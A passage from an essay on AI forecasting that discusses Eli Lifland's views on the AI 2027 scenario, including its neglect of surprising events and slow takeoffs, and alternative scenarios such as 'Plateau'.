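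Another complaint is that these maps leave out slow or ordinary futures. Lifland worries about the opposite error, leaving out shocking events. If such an event has a 3% chance each month, a writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include one, yet the chance of at least one over three years is about 67%. He thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few of them. He told AXRP that slower takeoffs were plausible, with about a one in five chance of ten years or more between automated coding and superintelligence. He considers them harder to analyse and less pressing, because people could deal with them later.

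That is a fair reason to study fast takeoffs first, but some decisions must be made before anyone knows whether takeoff will be fast. A president who signs a long halt in 2027 accepts its downsides whether or not an explosion was coming, and a map without slow futures makes those downsides easy to miss. Other groups have written some of the missing scenarios, including the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau". *AI 2027* offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, and Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones arrived.
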